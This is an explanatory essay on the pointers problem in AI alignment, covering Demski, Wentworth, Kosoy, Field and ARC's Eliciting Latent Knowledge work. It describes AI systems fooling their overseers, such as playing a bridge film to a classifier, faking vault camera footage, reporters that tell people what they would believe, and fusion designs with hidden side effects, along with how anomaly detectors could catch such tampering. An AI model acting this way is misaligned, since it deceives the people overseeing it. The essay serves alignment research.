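In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski turned to goals about the outside world. Suppose designers want an AI to build bridges. They could use recordings of bridge-building and of other things to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to recognize bridge-building in the pictures from the AI's camera. The AI could then satisfy the classifier by playing a film of bridge-building in front of the camera. The designers can add this trick to their examples of failure, but they can't foresee every trick, and the AI keeps getting smarter while the classifier stays the same.

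Separating prediction from goals works better. The AI learns a model of the world by trying to predict well, and the classifier takes states of that model as its input. The model then represents a film of a bridge as a state that contains a screen and no bridge. This approach can even handle an ontological crisis, because the AI can relearn the classifier from the original examples whenever its model changes.

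Demski found a serious flaw in it. Since people labelled the training examples, the AI could conclude that "bridge" means "whatever people labelled as a bridge in this training set". This concept always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. If people mislabelled 10 examples out of 1,000, the intended concept matches 990 labels and the unintended one matches all 1,000. More examples don't help, because people label those too, and the unintended concept matches whatever labels they give.

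Demski's tentative remedy was to ask people about examples set in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything, because the two hypotheses give different answers there. But the AI would have to explain its model in terms that people understand, so the designers would need a translation before they could check the pointer.

### Wentworth's model of a person

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took the name from Demski's posts when he wrote *The Pointers Problem* in 2020. He wasn't certain they meant the same problem, but Demski replied that they did. Wentworth considered the problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates humans.

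Wentworth had arrived at the problem through economics. In the theory of the firm, economists study why companies exist and how they organize themselves. One difficulty is that sometimes nobody can tell, even in hindsight, who made a mistake. Wentworth noticed that sometimes we can't tell how good an outcome was either. Suppose you pay someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You care whether your name is on the plaque, but if someone leaves it off at the last minute, you may never find out.

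His model of a person is an idealized one. The person's world model is a causal graph over variables $X$, and she chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$E[u(X) \mid do(A = a)]$$

Here $u$ is her utility function, and "do" means that she works out what would happen if she set the action $A$ to $a$. She stands outside the world she reasons about, which avoids the puzzles about agents that have to model themselves. She also updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability, so any remaining difficulty can't be due to human irrationality.

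A graph of the whole world would not fit in anyone's head. Wentworth's person therefore stores rules for generating parts of the graph, and applies them only when a question calls for it. Programmers call this lazy evaluation. It lets a short program represent an infinite list by computing only the entries that someone asks for. Her utility function works in the same way. Suppose $u = f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + \dots$, with one term for each person on Earth, and she is choosing between two actions that affect only the third person. Then

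$$E[u \mid do(a)] - E[u \mid do(b)] = E[f_3(X_3) \mid do(a)] - E[f_3(X_3) \mid do(b)]$$

because the billions of other terms cancel. She can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him, and she never needs to work out how good the whole world is.

The key assumption is that most of her variables are latent, and that her utility depends mostly on the latent ones. Her observations don't determine the values of these variables. For example, even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

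### Two intuitions and a type error

Wentworth starts from two intuitions that are hard to reconcile. A mother wants her son to be happy, and if he were only pretending, she would not have what she wanted. This suggests her values depend on the actual state of the world. But she values things like sons and happiness, which are categories in her model of the world, rather than an arrangement of quantum fields, and some of the categories people care about may not match anything real. This suggests the inputs to her values exist only in her model.

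In Wentworth's model, the first intuition comes from the difference between $u$ and $E[u]$. A person can calculate only $E[u]$, but she cares about $u$ itself. If a relative disappeared ten years ago, she may want him to have lived happily since then, although she will never know whether he did. The second intuition is also right, because the inputs to $u$ are the variables $X$ in her model.

In programming, a type error occurs when an operation is applied to the wrong kind of input, such as taking the square root of a name. Wentworth argues that talk of values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, because it applies $u$ to the world, which does not come as a list of the variables in the person's model. Programmers often fix type errors by converting the input, and the pointers problem amounts to finding the conversion. Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, if any, in the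 environment or in another world model correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means here.

If the AI's variables are $Y$, a full solution would supply a function $g_i$ for each variable $X_i$ that her utility depends on. The AI could then maximize the expected value of $u(g_1(Y), g_2(Y), \dots)$. Together, these functions make up the translation map $\phi$ that the standard definition of alignment leaves out. Wentworth says that without them, it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to learn her values. He compares learning values without these functions to learning to imitate a text-search program without access to any text.

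He doubts that the functions always exist but thinks some clearly do. Trees are a pattern that occurs in many places, and studying one tree tells you something about others. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that. He later developed this idea into the theory of natural latents, variables that very different models can be expected to share.

### Four failures

In the first of Wentworth's cases, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country the news rarely covers. Unless the AI already knows that this matters, the pictures probably won't show it, and she will rank that world about as highly as one without the genocide. Other pictures include news reports of mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. Wentworth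 points out that the obvious diagnosis, that the AI is maximizing her estimate of $u$ instead of $u$ itself, already assumes a solution to the pointers problem, because her estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value for it to differ from.

She could rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. This might work if she had unlimited computing power and an accurate model, and knew exactly where the AI's actions fitted into it. A real person has none of these. "Accurate" is also hard to define here. We usually judge a model by how well it predicts what we see and hear, but in this case her latent variables need to be accurate, and it is hard to say what that would mean if nothing in the world corresponds to them.

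The AI might try to infer her values from her behaviour. But her choices reveal nothing about how much she values the happiness of people whom those choices will never affect. A short derivation in the comments on *The Pointers Problem* extends this to everything latent. Split her variables into observations $O$ and latent variables $L$, and average out the latent ones to get a new utility function:

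$$u'(o, a) = E[u(o, L) \mid O = o, do(A = a)]$$

A person who cared only about her observations and actions, with utilities given by $u'$, would make the same choices. For example, suppose she values her friend's happiness at 1 and his unhappiness at 0, and thinks he is happy with probability 0.9 if he smiles and 0.1 if he doesn't. She will act like someone who values a smile at 0.9 and its absence at 0.1. The difference matters once an AI can do things that she can't, such as giving him a drug that makes people smile.

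The last case concerns errors in the human's model. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt had warned that an AI that treats human values as a latent variable may get them badly wrong if its model is misspecified. Wentworth thinks the problem is worse, because the inputs to those values are latent variables in the human's model, which may also be misspecified. Designers don't get to choose that model, although they can improve the AI's.

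The cases grouped under this name involve several different but closely related problems, which Demski separated in a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). One is that people lack the processing power to evaluate options fully, which explains most of the hidden genocide case. Another is that many different values fit the same behaviour, as in the case of the people one never meets. Both problems would remain even if the AI used exactly the same variables as the person. Demski took Wentworth's main subject to be ontology mismatch, which is essential only to the last case and to actions that don't fit into the person's model.

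An AI that uses the person's model may make wrong predictions, but if it uses a better model, the variables that her values depend on may be undefined.

### Demski's reply: use the prior that people would endorse

Demski questioned the first half of the dilemma. From the person's point of view, the AI should use her beliefs, because that maximizes expected utility as she sees it. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't, she has good reason to distrust its plans, even if it has her utility function exactly right.

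An AI that uses a person's beliefs doesn't have to be as ignorant as she is. Suppose she thinks a mushroom has a 50% chance of being poisonous, and that a certain AI system judges mushrooms correctly 99% of the time. If the system calls the mushroom poisonous, her own prior implies a 99% chance that it is. An AI that starts from her prior and updates on the verdict will reach the same number. So the AI loses nothing by using her beliefs if she trusts the better model, and if she doesn't, it won't act on predictions she would reject.

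Demski had made a similar proposal before. People's actual beliefs are often irrational, and one reader had answered, "I REALLY don't want that or anything like that." In replying to Wentworth, Demski therefore uses the prior that people would endorse on reflection. On this view, people also have preferences about how their values should be carried from one ontology into another. The AI should learn how they would want this done, rather than have a general matching procedure imposed on it.

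Depression is the main example in Demski's follow-up. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes several symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. With five symptoms, the first model needs one latent variable and five links, while the second needs no latent variable but up to ten links. The first is simpler, which is a good practical reason to use it. But a person who believes the first model believes in an extra fact, which could in principle vary while the symptoms stayed the same. If she wants to eliminate depression, an AI that models only the symptoms has no variable for that condition.

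In Wentworth's approach, the AI would find the most faithful translation of "depression" and work on that. Demski objected that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of relying on the best available one. It is also not obvious why the person should want a translation at all. She needs to believe that the AI's estimates track the truth about depression, as she understands it. Tracking her own estimates would not be enough, since the AI could achieve that by fooling her.

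She can also believe that the AI tracks depression better than she does. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most of us would trust this person's judgement of how depressed someone is over our own, even if we couldn't follow the theory. Demski therefore suggests that an AI should maximize our values using the models that we believe best track what we care about.

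This gives "aligned" a meaning even when no one can write down a translation map, but makes that meaning depend on the person's judgement of the AI. An AI that successfully deceived her would pass the test if we used her actual beliefs. Deception should be less of a problem if we instead use the beliefs she would endorse on reflection, but then someone has to define good reflection.

Wentworth accepted much of this, including that cases with no correspondence require philosophical work. He still thought that a general way to match variables probably exists, as long as it can report when it finds no match, which is close to the graceful failure Demski asked for. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how often a match exists, and Wentworth expected few failures in practice.

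### Learning that there are no ghosts

Wentworth's example of a variable with no counterpart is the happiness of ghosts. Several readers didn't see the difficulty, reasoning that if there are no ghosts, then none are unhappy and the AI has nothing to do.

Demski changed the example so that more depends on the ghosts. Suppose that you and almost everyone you know try to make your ancestors' ghosts happy, and that this is how you justify honesty, diligence and not murdering family members. An AI may still have no trouble if your beliefs already determine how you would react to learning that ghosts don't exist, because it could predict your reaction and act accordingly. So Demski added that you would not trust your reaction. You would eventually settle on new beliefs and a new way to live, but you can't be confident in advance that they would be good ones.

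Demski describes three possible reactions. You might keep the values without the explanations, and still think that lying is wrong. You might drop every value you had explained in terms of ghosts, leaving physical pleasure, beauty and some kinds of dancing, but little concern for truth or family. Or you might try to work out which values you would have held anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Demski adds that you could keep your values and justify them by a more abstract idea of pleasing your ancestors, which doesn't require the ancestors to be around.

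These reactions lead to different actions. Suppose you ask an AI whether to tell a dying uncle a comforting lie. Honesty still counts against the lie under the first reaction but no longer does under the second. Neither your original utility function nor any fact about ghosts determines which reaction is right. Demski writes that you would need "philosophical help", and regards this as the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

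One commenter thought it very sceptical to suppose that almost nothing we care about could survive in a more accurate picture of the world. Few people base their whole morality on ghosts, and someone can want more tables even if tables aren't fundamental. The commenter suggested that an AI should work out which concepts we have, adjust them in ways we would endorse, and use the adjusted concepts. Demski agreed and said the problem was with designs that don't do this. When Demski proposed something similar in 2018, many readers thought the AI should use its own, better concepts.

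### Does an AI that understands English have the pointers already?

AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in the comments on *The Pointers Problem*. He asked why the problem isn't solved by the AI's own understanding, since an advanced AI will probably understand very well what people mean by their words, and even what a wiser version of them would want the words to refer to.

Wentworth answered that the AI has to do what people mean as well as know it. Suppose someone trains an AI to maximize how often he presses a button, and promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he has in mind and still give him a design with harmful side effects that he won't notice until after he presses the button.

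Wentworth had defined the pointers problem as finding the variables that correspond to a person's concepts. Ngo thought that getting the AI to care about those variables was a different problem, one of motivation. If the AI understands English, the person can find the variables by saying what he wants. Ngo imagined an alien who talks with us about happiness until we agree on what the word refers to, but who doesn't care whether humans are happy. Our difficulty with the alien has little in common with the one we have with a child who believes in ghosts.

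Wentworth replied that variables can exist in the AI's model without anyone knowing which ones they are. The designers need to identify them, or point to them some other way, before they can build a training signal. Ngo objected that what counts as a pointer would then depend on the listener. An English sentence would be enough for an obedient alien, but another kind of alien might need rewards, and a third might need neurosurgery. Wentworth thought that every case required specifying what we mean precisely enough that the specification could be used to get the AI to do it. Whether the AI follows the specification is a separate question.

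Ngo was right to separate the two problems, and motivation can be left aside when defining alignment. An agent can't be aligned or misaligned with "make people happy" until "happy" picks out something in its model, however motivated it may be. But Ngo also assumes that understanding English is enough to establish this link, and another commenter questioned that assumption by distinguishing two senses of "understand". In one, the AI knows which things in its own model a person's concepts correspond to, so that both refer to the same things in the world. In the other, the AI is very good at predicting how people will behave when they hear or use certain words, and at using words to influence them. It isn't obvious that getting better at predicting and influencing people ever leads an AI to understand in the first sense.

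An AI could predict perfectly that officials in California will call the brain-dead patient dead and that officials in New Jersey will call her alive, and still have no answer to whether she is alive. It could also predict everything people will ever say about ghosts. Language models are now very good at this kind of prediction, but finding out whether they also share people's concepts requires experiments on their internal workings.

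Another comment gives an example with more practical importance, in which a person's concept of a fusion generator may include safety features while the AI's may include only what makes fusion efficient. Both would use the same words with different meanings, much as physicists before and after a scientific revolution do with "gravity". This generator fails for a different reason than Wentworth's button, because the AI knows about the button's unwanted side effects but may not count the generator's as part of the question.

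### Kosoy's route: put the map into the prior

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, reviewed Wentworth's essay. She thought the question was important but not very new, since de Blanc had studied almost the same one with a single agent that changes its model. She also thought the essay failed to account for the fact that people learn. A person has a prior over many possible world models, rather than one fixed model that is either right or wrong, and the person's utility function has to apply to all of them.

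Kosoy proposed a way to ensure this. It starts with a coarse model, which she calls the ontological model, with a set of states $S_{ont}$ and a reward function $r$ that gives each state a number. Its rules for how states change are deliberately incomplete, so they allow a range of probabilities where an ordinary model would give one. Each hypothesis in the person's prior is a more detailed model with its own set of states $S$ and an interpretation map $\iota$ from $S$ to $S_{ont}$. When this map translates what happens in the detailed model into coarse states, the result has to obey the coarse rules. The reward for a detailed state $s$ is then $r(\iota(s))$.

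This is de Blanc's composition again, but nobody has to find a map after the model changes, because the prior includes only hypotheses that come with one.

In the patient example, the coarse model has two states, alive and dead, and its only firm rule is that the dead stay dead. A detailed hypothesis has three states: healthy, brain-dead on a ventilator, and no heartbeat. If patients in the ventilated state sometimes recovered, that state could not map to "dead", because the coarse model doesn't allow recovery from death. Facts about how the world behaves can therefore rule out some translations. But if these patients never recover, the ventilated state can map to either "alive" or "dead". The prior can then contain two hypotheses that make identical predictions and differ only in whether the ventilated patient counts as alive.

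No observation can favour one of them over the other. If the prior gives the first a share $q$ of their combined probability, plan B scores $0.3 + 0.6q$ however much the agent learns. The same formula applies to a patient who counts as alive to degree $q$. Alignment is well defined here only because the prior already contains the judgement that was missing from the utility function. Kosoy lists such ambiguities among the open questions. Her earlier article *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, about agents that can't observe their own rewards, found that the problem is learnable only under some assumptions about the reward function.

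Like Demski, Kosoy wants the AI to use the person's prior as well as her utility function, so that switching it on is rational from her point of view. But if the person already acts almost optimally given her prior, it is unclear how an AI with the same prior could do better. Kosoy answers that the AI has different means of observing and acting. These can include a programmable computer, which in effect lets the AI consider more hypotheses than the person can.

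The fixed coarse model is probably the weakest part of the proposal. It suits someone whose basic categories never change and only need more detail. Demski's believer in ghosts would have "the ancestors are happy" among her coarse states, and every hypothesis in her prior would have to include conditions for when that state holds, even after she had stopped believing in ghosts.

### Mass, and words with two partial referents

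The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that a word can lack a definite referent without being like "ghost", which refers to nothing. His example was "mass" in Newton's physics. Newtonian physicists held that an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same however fast it moves relative to the observer. According to relativity, no quantity has both properties. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but increases with speed, while proper mass, the mass an object has at rest, stays the same but gives the wrong momentum.

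Newton was presumably talking about something, since most of what he said about mass was very nearly right. But Field argued that no fact makes one of the two quantities the real referent, and that "mass" partially denoted each of them. A Newtonian statement is true if it is true for both quantities, false if it is false for both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true, while "an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed" is neither, because it holds only for proper mass.

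The ambiguity matters more at higher speeds. At 30 metres per second, about motorway speed, an object's relativistic mass exceeds its proper mass by about five parts in a thousand trillion. At 60% of the speed of light, it is 25% greater. Someone in 1800 who wanted a cargo's mass to stay constant had a goal that was clear enough for any ship of the time but would be ambiguous for a spacecraft moving at 60% of the speed of light.

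Field's rule about truth has a natural counterpart for alignment. Let $\Phi$ be the set of acceptable translation maps. A policy is definitely aligned if it has the highest expected utility under every map in $\Phi$, and definitely not aligned if it has the highest under none. In the patient's case, plan A is best if the ventilated state counts as dead, and plan B is best if it counts as alive, so neither is definitely aligned. Suppose doctors find a plan C with probabilities of 0.7 for healthy, 0.25 for the ventilated state and 0.05 for no heartbeat. It scores 0.95 if the ventilated state counts as alive and 0.7 if it counts as dead. It beats plans A and B either way, so an agent could choose it without anyone having settled what death is.

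The rule does not help with ghosts. If no map is acceptable, $\Phi$ is empty and every policy trivially has the highest expected utility under every map in it, so the rule has to exclude that case. If $\Phi$ contains every possible map, including ones that count a healthy patient as dead, hardly any policy is definitely aligned. The main difficulty is deciding which maps are acceptable. Wentworth would look for the answer in the structure of the world, and Demski in what people endorse.

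## Asking an AI what it knows in human terms, 2021–2022

Designers could ask the AI to do the translating instead of writing a translation map themselves. If it could describe in ordinary language what its model contains, people could apply their values to its answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI to give such answers honestly. The problem, usually shortened to ELK, is to get a model to report facts that its predictions depend on but don't show.

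### A diamond in a vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and actuators, which are computer-controlled machinery such as doors and locks. The actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. A trained predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. The owner judges whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage the owner would approve of.

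Some of those actions may be bad. One sequence of actions might lock a robber out, while another lets the robber take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Both produce the same footage. More cameras would stop simple tricks, but the AI would then search for actions that fool all of them.

The predictor's calculation distinguishes the two cases, because it must represent the picture in order to forecast correctly that the picture will make the camera show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can provide correct answers only for situations they understand, so the trainers might begin by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They would hope that a reporter trained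 on these cases stays honest when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, the report assumes that the owner and the predictor both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Given the values of some variables, it yields probabilities for the rest. Real neural networks are messier, but a method meant to work for any predictor has to work for one that uses a Bayesian network.

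The owner's network might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a node for every point in space that records what is there. A reporter could search these points for the diamond and set the owner's node to match. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. It takes the values of the predictor's nodes, $z$, and answers $\tau(z)$, where $\tau$ is a translation map like the $\phi$ of earlier sections.

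The other reporter, the human simulator, uses only the footage $v$ and the actions $a$ to work out what a person who saw them would believe, which we can write as $h(v,a)$.

The labels can't distinguish the two reporters. Each label is a person's answer after seeing the footage and the actions, so it equals $h(v,a)$, and the human simulator matches it. If people judged every labelled case correctly and the predictor understood those cases too, each label is also the truth and equals $\tau(z)$, so the direct translator matches every label as well. Both reporters therefore have zero training error.

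| What happens | What people conclude from the footage | Can it serve as a training case? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | It is gone | Yes | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | It is there | No, since people would give the wrong label | No | Yes |

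The last case would separate them, but if the trainers included it and labelled it as people would, they would reward the human simulator. Demski's mislabelled bridges had already shown that errors in labels favour the wrong concept. ARC's example shows that perfect labels don't solve the problem either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for training strategies that depend only on an agent's behaviour.

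### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Since the reporters behave identically in training, Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how they work internally. They tested ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which that method produces a dishonest reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but the reporter's answer must be clearly wrong and the model must have the information that shows it is wrong.

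One proposal was to penalize complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, and only a few of these definitions if it answers questions about a single topic.

The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator stays the same size, because it depends only on the human model, but the translator's definitions can get longer. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor models solid objects, a fairly short rule might be enough. If it models molecules, atoms or fields, the rule has to bridge more levels and could eventually become more complex than the human model. The report calls this example unrealistic and says it couldn't continue forever, because the physical world has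 finite complexity. Still, it shows that the penalty favours honesty when the two ontologies are close but may favour the human simulator when they are far apart, which is when people most need a translation.

Another proposal was to penalize computation time. The human simulator has to reason from the footage using the person's model, even to answer one question, while the direct translator can reuse the results of reasoning the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes, collecting the relevant results could take longer than simulating a person.

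The penalty might still work if the training questions were hard enough to make simulation very slow. Working out the contents of an encrypted message would be slow, for example, but the predictor probably couldn't do it either, so the direct translator would gain nothing. The trainers would need questions that are hard to answer from the footage but that the predictor has already answered in making its forecast. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out such a dataset, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

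A variation penalizes the reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond. The human simulator has to wait for any later clue in the forecast footage, such as a tear in a fake screen, and the predictor computes that footage last. The breaker then imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show a diamond permanently, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or the owner's belief in it is settled can therefore finish before an honest one.

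None of the proposals worked in the worst case. Christiano still gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### When the human categories disappear

The trainers could also try to improve the labels. They could get them from someone who operates the vault and knows about tricks that an observer would miss, or use AI assistants to help people learn more science. Either change would expose a reporter that simulates the original observer, but not one that simulates the better-informed person. A strong AI might still use facts that no person has learned.

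Christiano and colleagues therefore considered an extreme version, in which people change their own Bayesian network in whatever way lets them predict best. Ideally the new network would add an account of transistors and keep the nodes for "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, it would contain no familiar nodes. People who had adopted an AI's model in this way would face de Blanc's ontological crisis, because they could predict the footage very well but it isn't clear how they could label anything except the footage.

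An AI might reason about atoms where people reason about objects, or predict society from principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs. ARC worried most about messy mismatches, where the AI's variables are neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours and might not look like concepts to us.

The definition of the direct translator requires each node in the human's model to correspond to some function of the predictor's nodes, but not necessarily to a single node. For example, the diamond's location corresponds to the contents of many points in space. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes such functions as likely to exist but doesn't prove that they do, and it gives no general rule for choosing between several functions that fit.

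The report also doesn't define what it means for a model to know something, but it lists signs of knowledge. One sign is that some feature of the AI's calculation reliably tracks the thing in question, and this tracking improves the AI's predictions. According to the report, a formal definition is unlikely until someone has solved the problem, and until then people have to judge whether a model knows something.

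This works only because Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to "narrow elicitation". They want answers to questions that already make sense to the person, in situations where anyone who understood what had happened would agree on the answer. They discuss several borderline cases to show where the limit lies.

In one example, the AI describes the world as fields that change constantly, and someone asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. The AI's model may contain no lasting objects, but it should still say yes, because "the same chair" is how she explains why the chair looks as it did before. If someone had secretly replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, whether it is the same chair would be debatable, and the report doesn't require a particular answer. But it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. A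 good translation therefore has to preserve the person's explanations as well as her predictions, which rules out some translations without settling every question of identity.

Another example is someone who believes that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, she will blame miasma. Christiano and colleagues would like an AI that knows about viruses to agree that miasma was responsible, since something real causes the pattern she calls miasma. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests, they would want the AI to say that miasma wasn't responsible. But they wouldn't count a wrong answer against a training method, because her concept is too imprecise and they regard clarifying it as a philosophical problem. This puts the case outside narrow elicitation, and Demski's ghosts would presumably fall outside it too.

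"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that narrow elicitation may be enough for safety, because people who remain safe can leave hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Each person would choose whom to trust with her decisions, usually herself a day later, based on plain facts such as whether she had been able to eat. That later self would choose again, and these choices would gradually lead to someone wise enough to judge the far future. The report also argues that the AI would rarely need to classify strange cases, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

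### Could labels about diamonds settle questions of value?

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a 2022 essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a general solution to this problem would be suspiciously powerful. The essay describes a hypothetical algorithm that uses a finite set of labels to find a reporter for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The labels come from an easy set $E_0$, in which people always know the answer. To be safe, the reporter must never say yes when the truth is no, although it may say no when the truth is yes. To be useful, it must also say yes in at least one case outside $E_0$.

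Because every yes is reliable, the trainers can add the new cases to their labelled data, which gives a larger easy set $E_1$. They can then train another predictor, perhaps with different sensors, and run the algorithm again to get $E_2$. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the sets keep growing:

$$E_0 \subset E_1 \subset E_2 \subset \dots$$

According to the essay, this process can stop only when it has covered every case. A few people's answers about ordinary diamonds would then determine whether a diamond is present in any situation, however strange.

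According to the essay, this is hard to believe because people extend their concepts to suit their purposes. In its example, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organizers could reasonably have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose one according to their goals. The algorithm's labels contain only answers to factual questions, so it isn't clear where the algorithm could have learned about anyone's goals.

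In the comments on the essay, a co-author describes an operation that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its mirrored molecules are incompatible with all the food on Earth. A system that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs might approve the operation. Mirroring a diamond, by contrast, changes nothing its owner cares about. Moving or rotating the dog is also harmless, so a system that treats mirroring differently needs to know something about what people value in dogs.

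The authors admit they have no formal proof of impossibility. One commenter found a gap in the claim that the process must eventually cover every case. Suppose the question is whether a text is about astrology, and the easy cases are short texts. An algorithm could delete a blank space from the end of a text that is slightly too long and then classify the rest. Each repetition adds new cases with more blank spaces, but the algorithm never learns to classify a text that is long because it has many words. The author agreed that the argument might need a stronger assumption, for example that each round solves a certain percentage of the remaining cases.

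Several commenters objected that repetition can't create information. If someone has already drawn every conclusion that the original labels support, they will learn nothing from new labels derived from those conclusions. The author replied that the rounds might be steps in one long calculation. If so, the objection leaves open how much the original labels imply.

The commenter who thought of the blank spaces also offered a simpler argument that involves no repetition. If two settings have identical labels but different correct answers to some new case, an algorithm that is given only the labels and the same background information can't tell the settings apart, so it is safe only if it answers no in both. In the hospital example, two families might give the same answers about every patient they have ever met and still disagree about whether a ventilated patient is alive.

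The author thought this argument would also show that ordinary machine learning is impossible. Labelled pictures of cats and dogs always fit some question other than the intended one, but in practice programs learn the intended one. This reply works well for cats and dogs, because almost everyone extends those labels in the same way and an occasional mistake is acceptable. It is much weaker for a system that must never wrongly say yes, or for concepts that people extend differently. The argument from two settings therefore supports the essay's main point better than the growing sets do.

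### Does "diamond" need a boundary in every case?

The essay assumes that the question has a true answer in every case it considers. One commenter replied that this assumes our intuitions about diamonds have already been completed, and that completing them is "the whole ball game". If someone takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, there may be no fact about whether the original diamond is still in the vault. A reporter could answer the easy cases and some of the hard but clear ones, and call the rest ambiguous. The AI would then look for plans that lead to a clear yes.

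The author asked what a safety guarantee could mean if there were no true answer, but a guarantee can apply to the cases that have one. The essay's own definitions let designers exclude awkward cases, such as a diamond ground to dust, yet its conclusion about values depends on including them.

The objection leaves much of ARC's project viable. When a strong AI replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, people can't tell, but the diamond has unambiguously been replaced. Most of the dangers that concern ARC are similarly unambiguous, and answering correctly doesn't require a definition of "diamond" that covers every possible world.

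A harder problem is how the reporter would recognize an ambiguous case. The author argues that this also requires knowledge of human values, and the example of the mirrored dog supports that claim. A very cautious reporter might avoid needing that knowledge by calling anything sufficiently strange ambiguous, including mirrored diamonds, but this would mean rejecting many harmless plans.

Caution can also amount to a value judgement. In the hospital example, if only plans A and B are available, an AI that counts only clear recoveries will choose plan A, just as it would if it had decided that the ventilated patient is dead. Leaving the boundary undefined is harmless when an option like plan C is available, because plan C is best wherever the boundary lies.

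### Looking for unusual reasons

A system that treats every anomaly as suspect may not need a full translation between the AI's terms and human ones, because it only has to detect anomalies. By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working almost entirely on an approach of this kind, which Christiano described in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

The trainers start with cases where the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They look for an explanation of why the predictor's calculations produce images of a diamond in those cases. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Nobody has to identify that arrangement as a diamond. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, the trainers check whether the same explanation still applies. It doesn't apply if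 a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, because the swap disturbs the original arrangement of atoms. Christiano argues that the explanation would fail even if the fake were a replica with every atom in the right place.

In practice the diamond may appear safe for many reasons, and the training data might include a few undetected cases of tampering. In the simplest version, each training case has one reason, and reason $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the cases. The trainers choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that they believe is larger than the total share of bad reasons. A set of reasons $S$ is "plausibly good" if

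$$\sum_{i \in S} p_i \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

The system accepts a new case only if every plausibly good set of reasons explains it. Suppose that in 95% of the training cases nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 4.9% a locked door stopped a robber, and in 0.1% someone faked the footage. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1%, so that a plausibly good set must explain at least 99% of the training cases. Such a set must include the locked door, because the other two reasons cover only 95.1%. It can leave out the fake footage, because the other two cover 99.9%. So the system accepts a new case that involves a locked door and flags one that involves fake footage, although nobody told it which reason was bad.

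It would also flag a clever new defence, because that defence accounts for none of the training cases. Christiano considered this a severe problem, because people want capable AI partly for its new solutions. He suggested adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When any real defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A robber who takes it has to fool both sensors. The system could look for the cause that normally makes the two readings agree, and check that the same cause still explains their agreement.

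This would partly solve the pointers problem for "the diamond is safe", because it picks out a variable in the AI's model by its causal role. ARC mostly put the idea aside until it had a better theory of explanations.

The method can reveal a border case without resolving it. A detector that had learned why patients' hearts normally keep beating would detect that a machine was doing the breathing. It might flag the brain-dead patient for this reason, but it might also flag someone on a ventilator during routine surgery. In both cases, the flag would show that the heartbeat no longer had its usual explanation, and doctors would still have to decide what counts as death.

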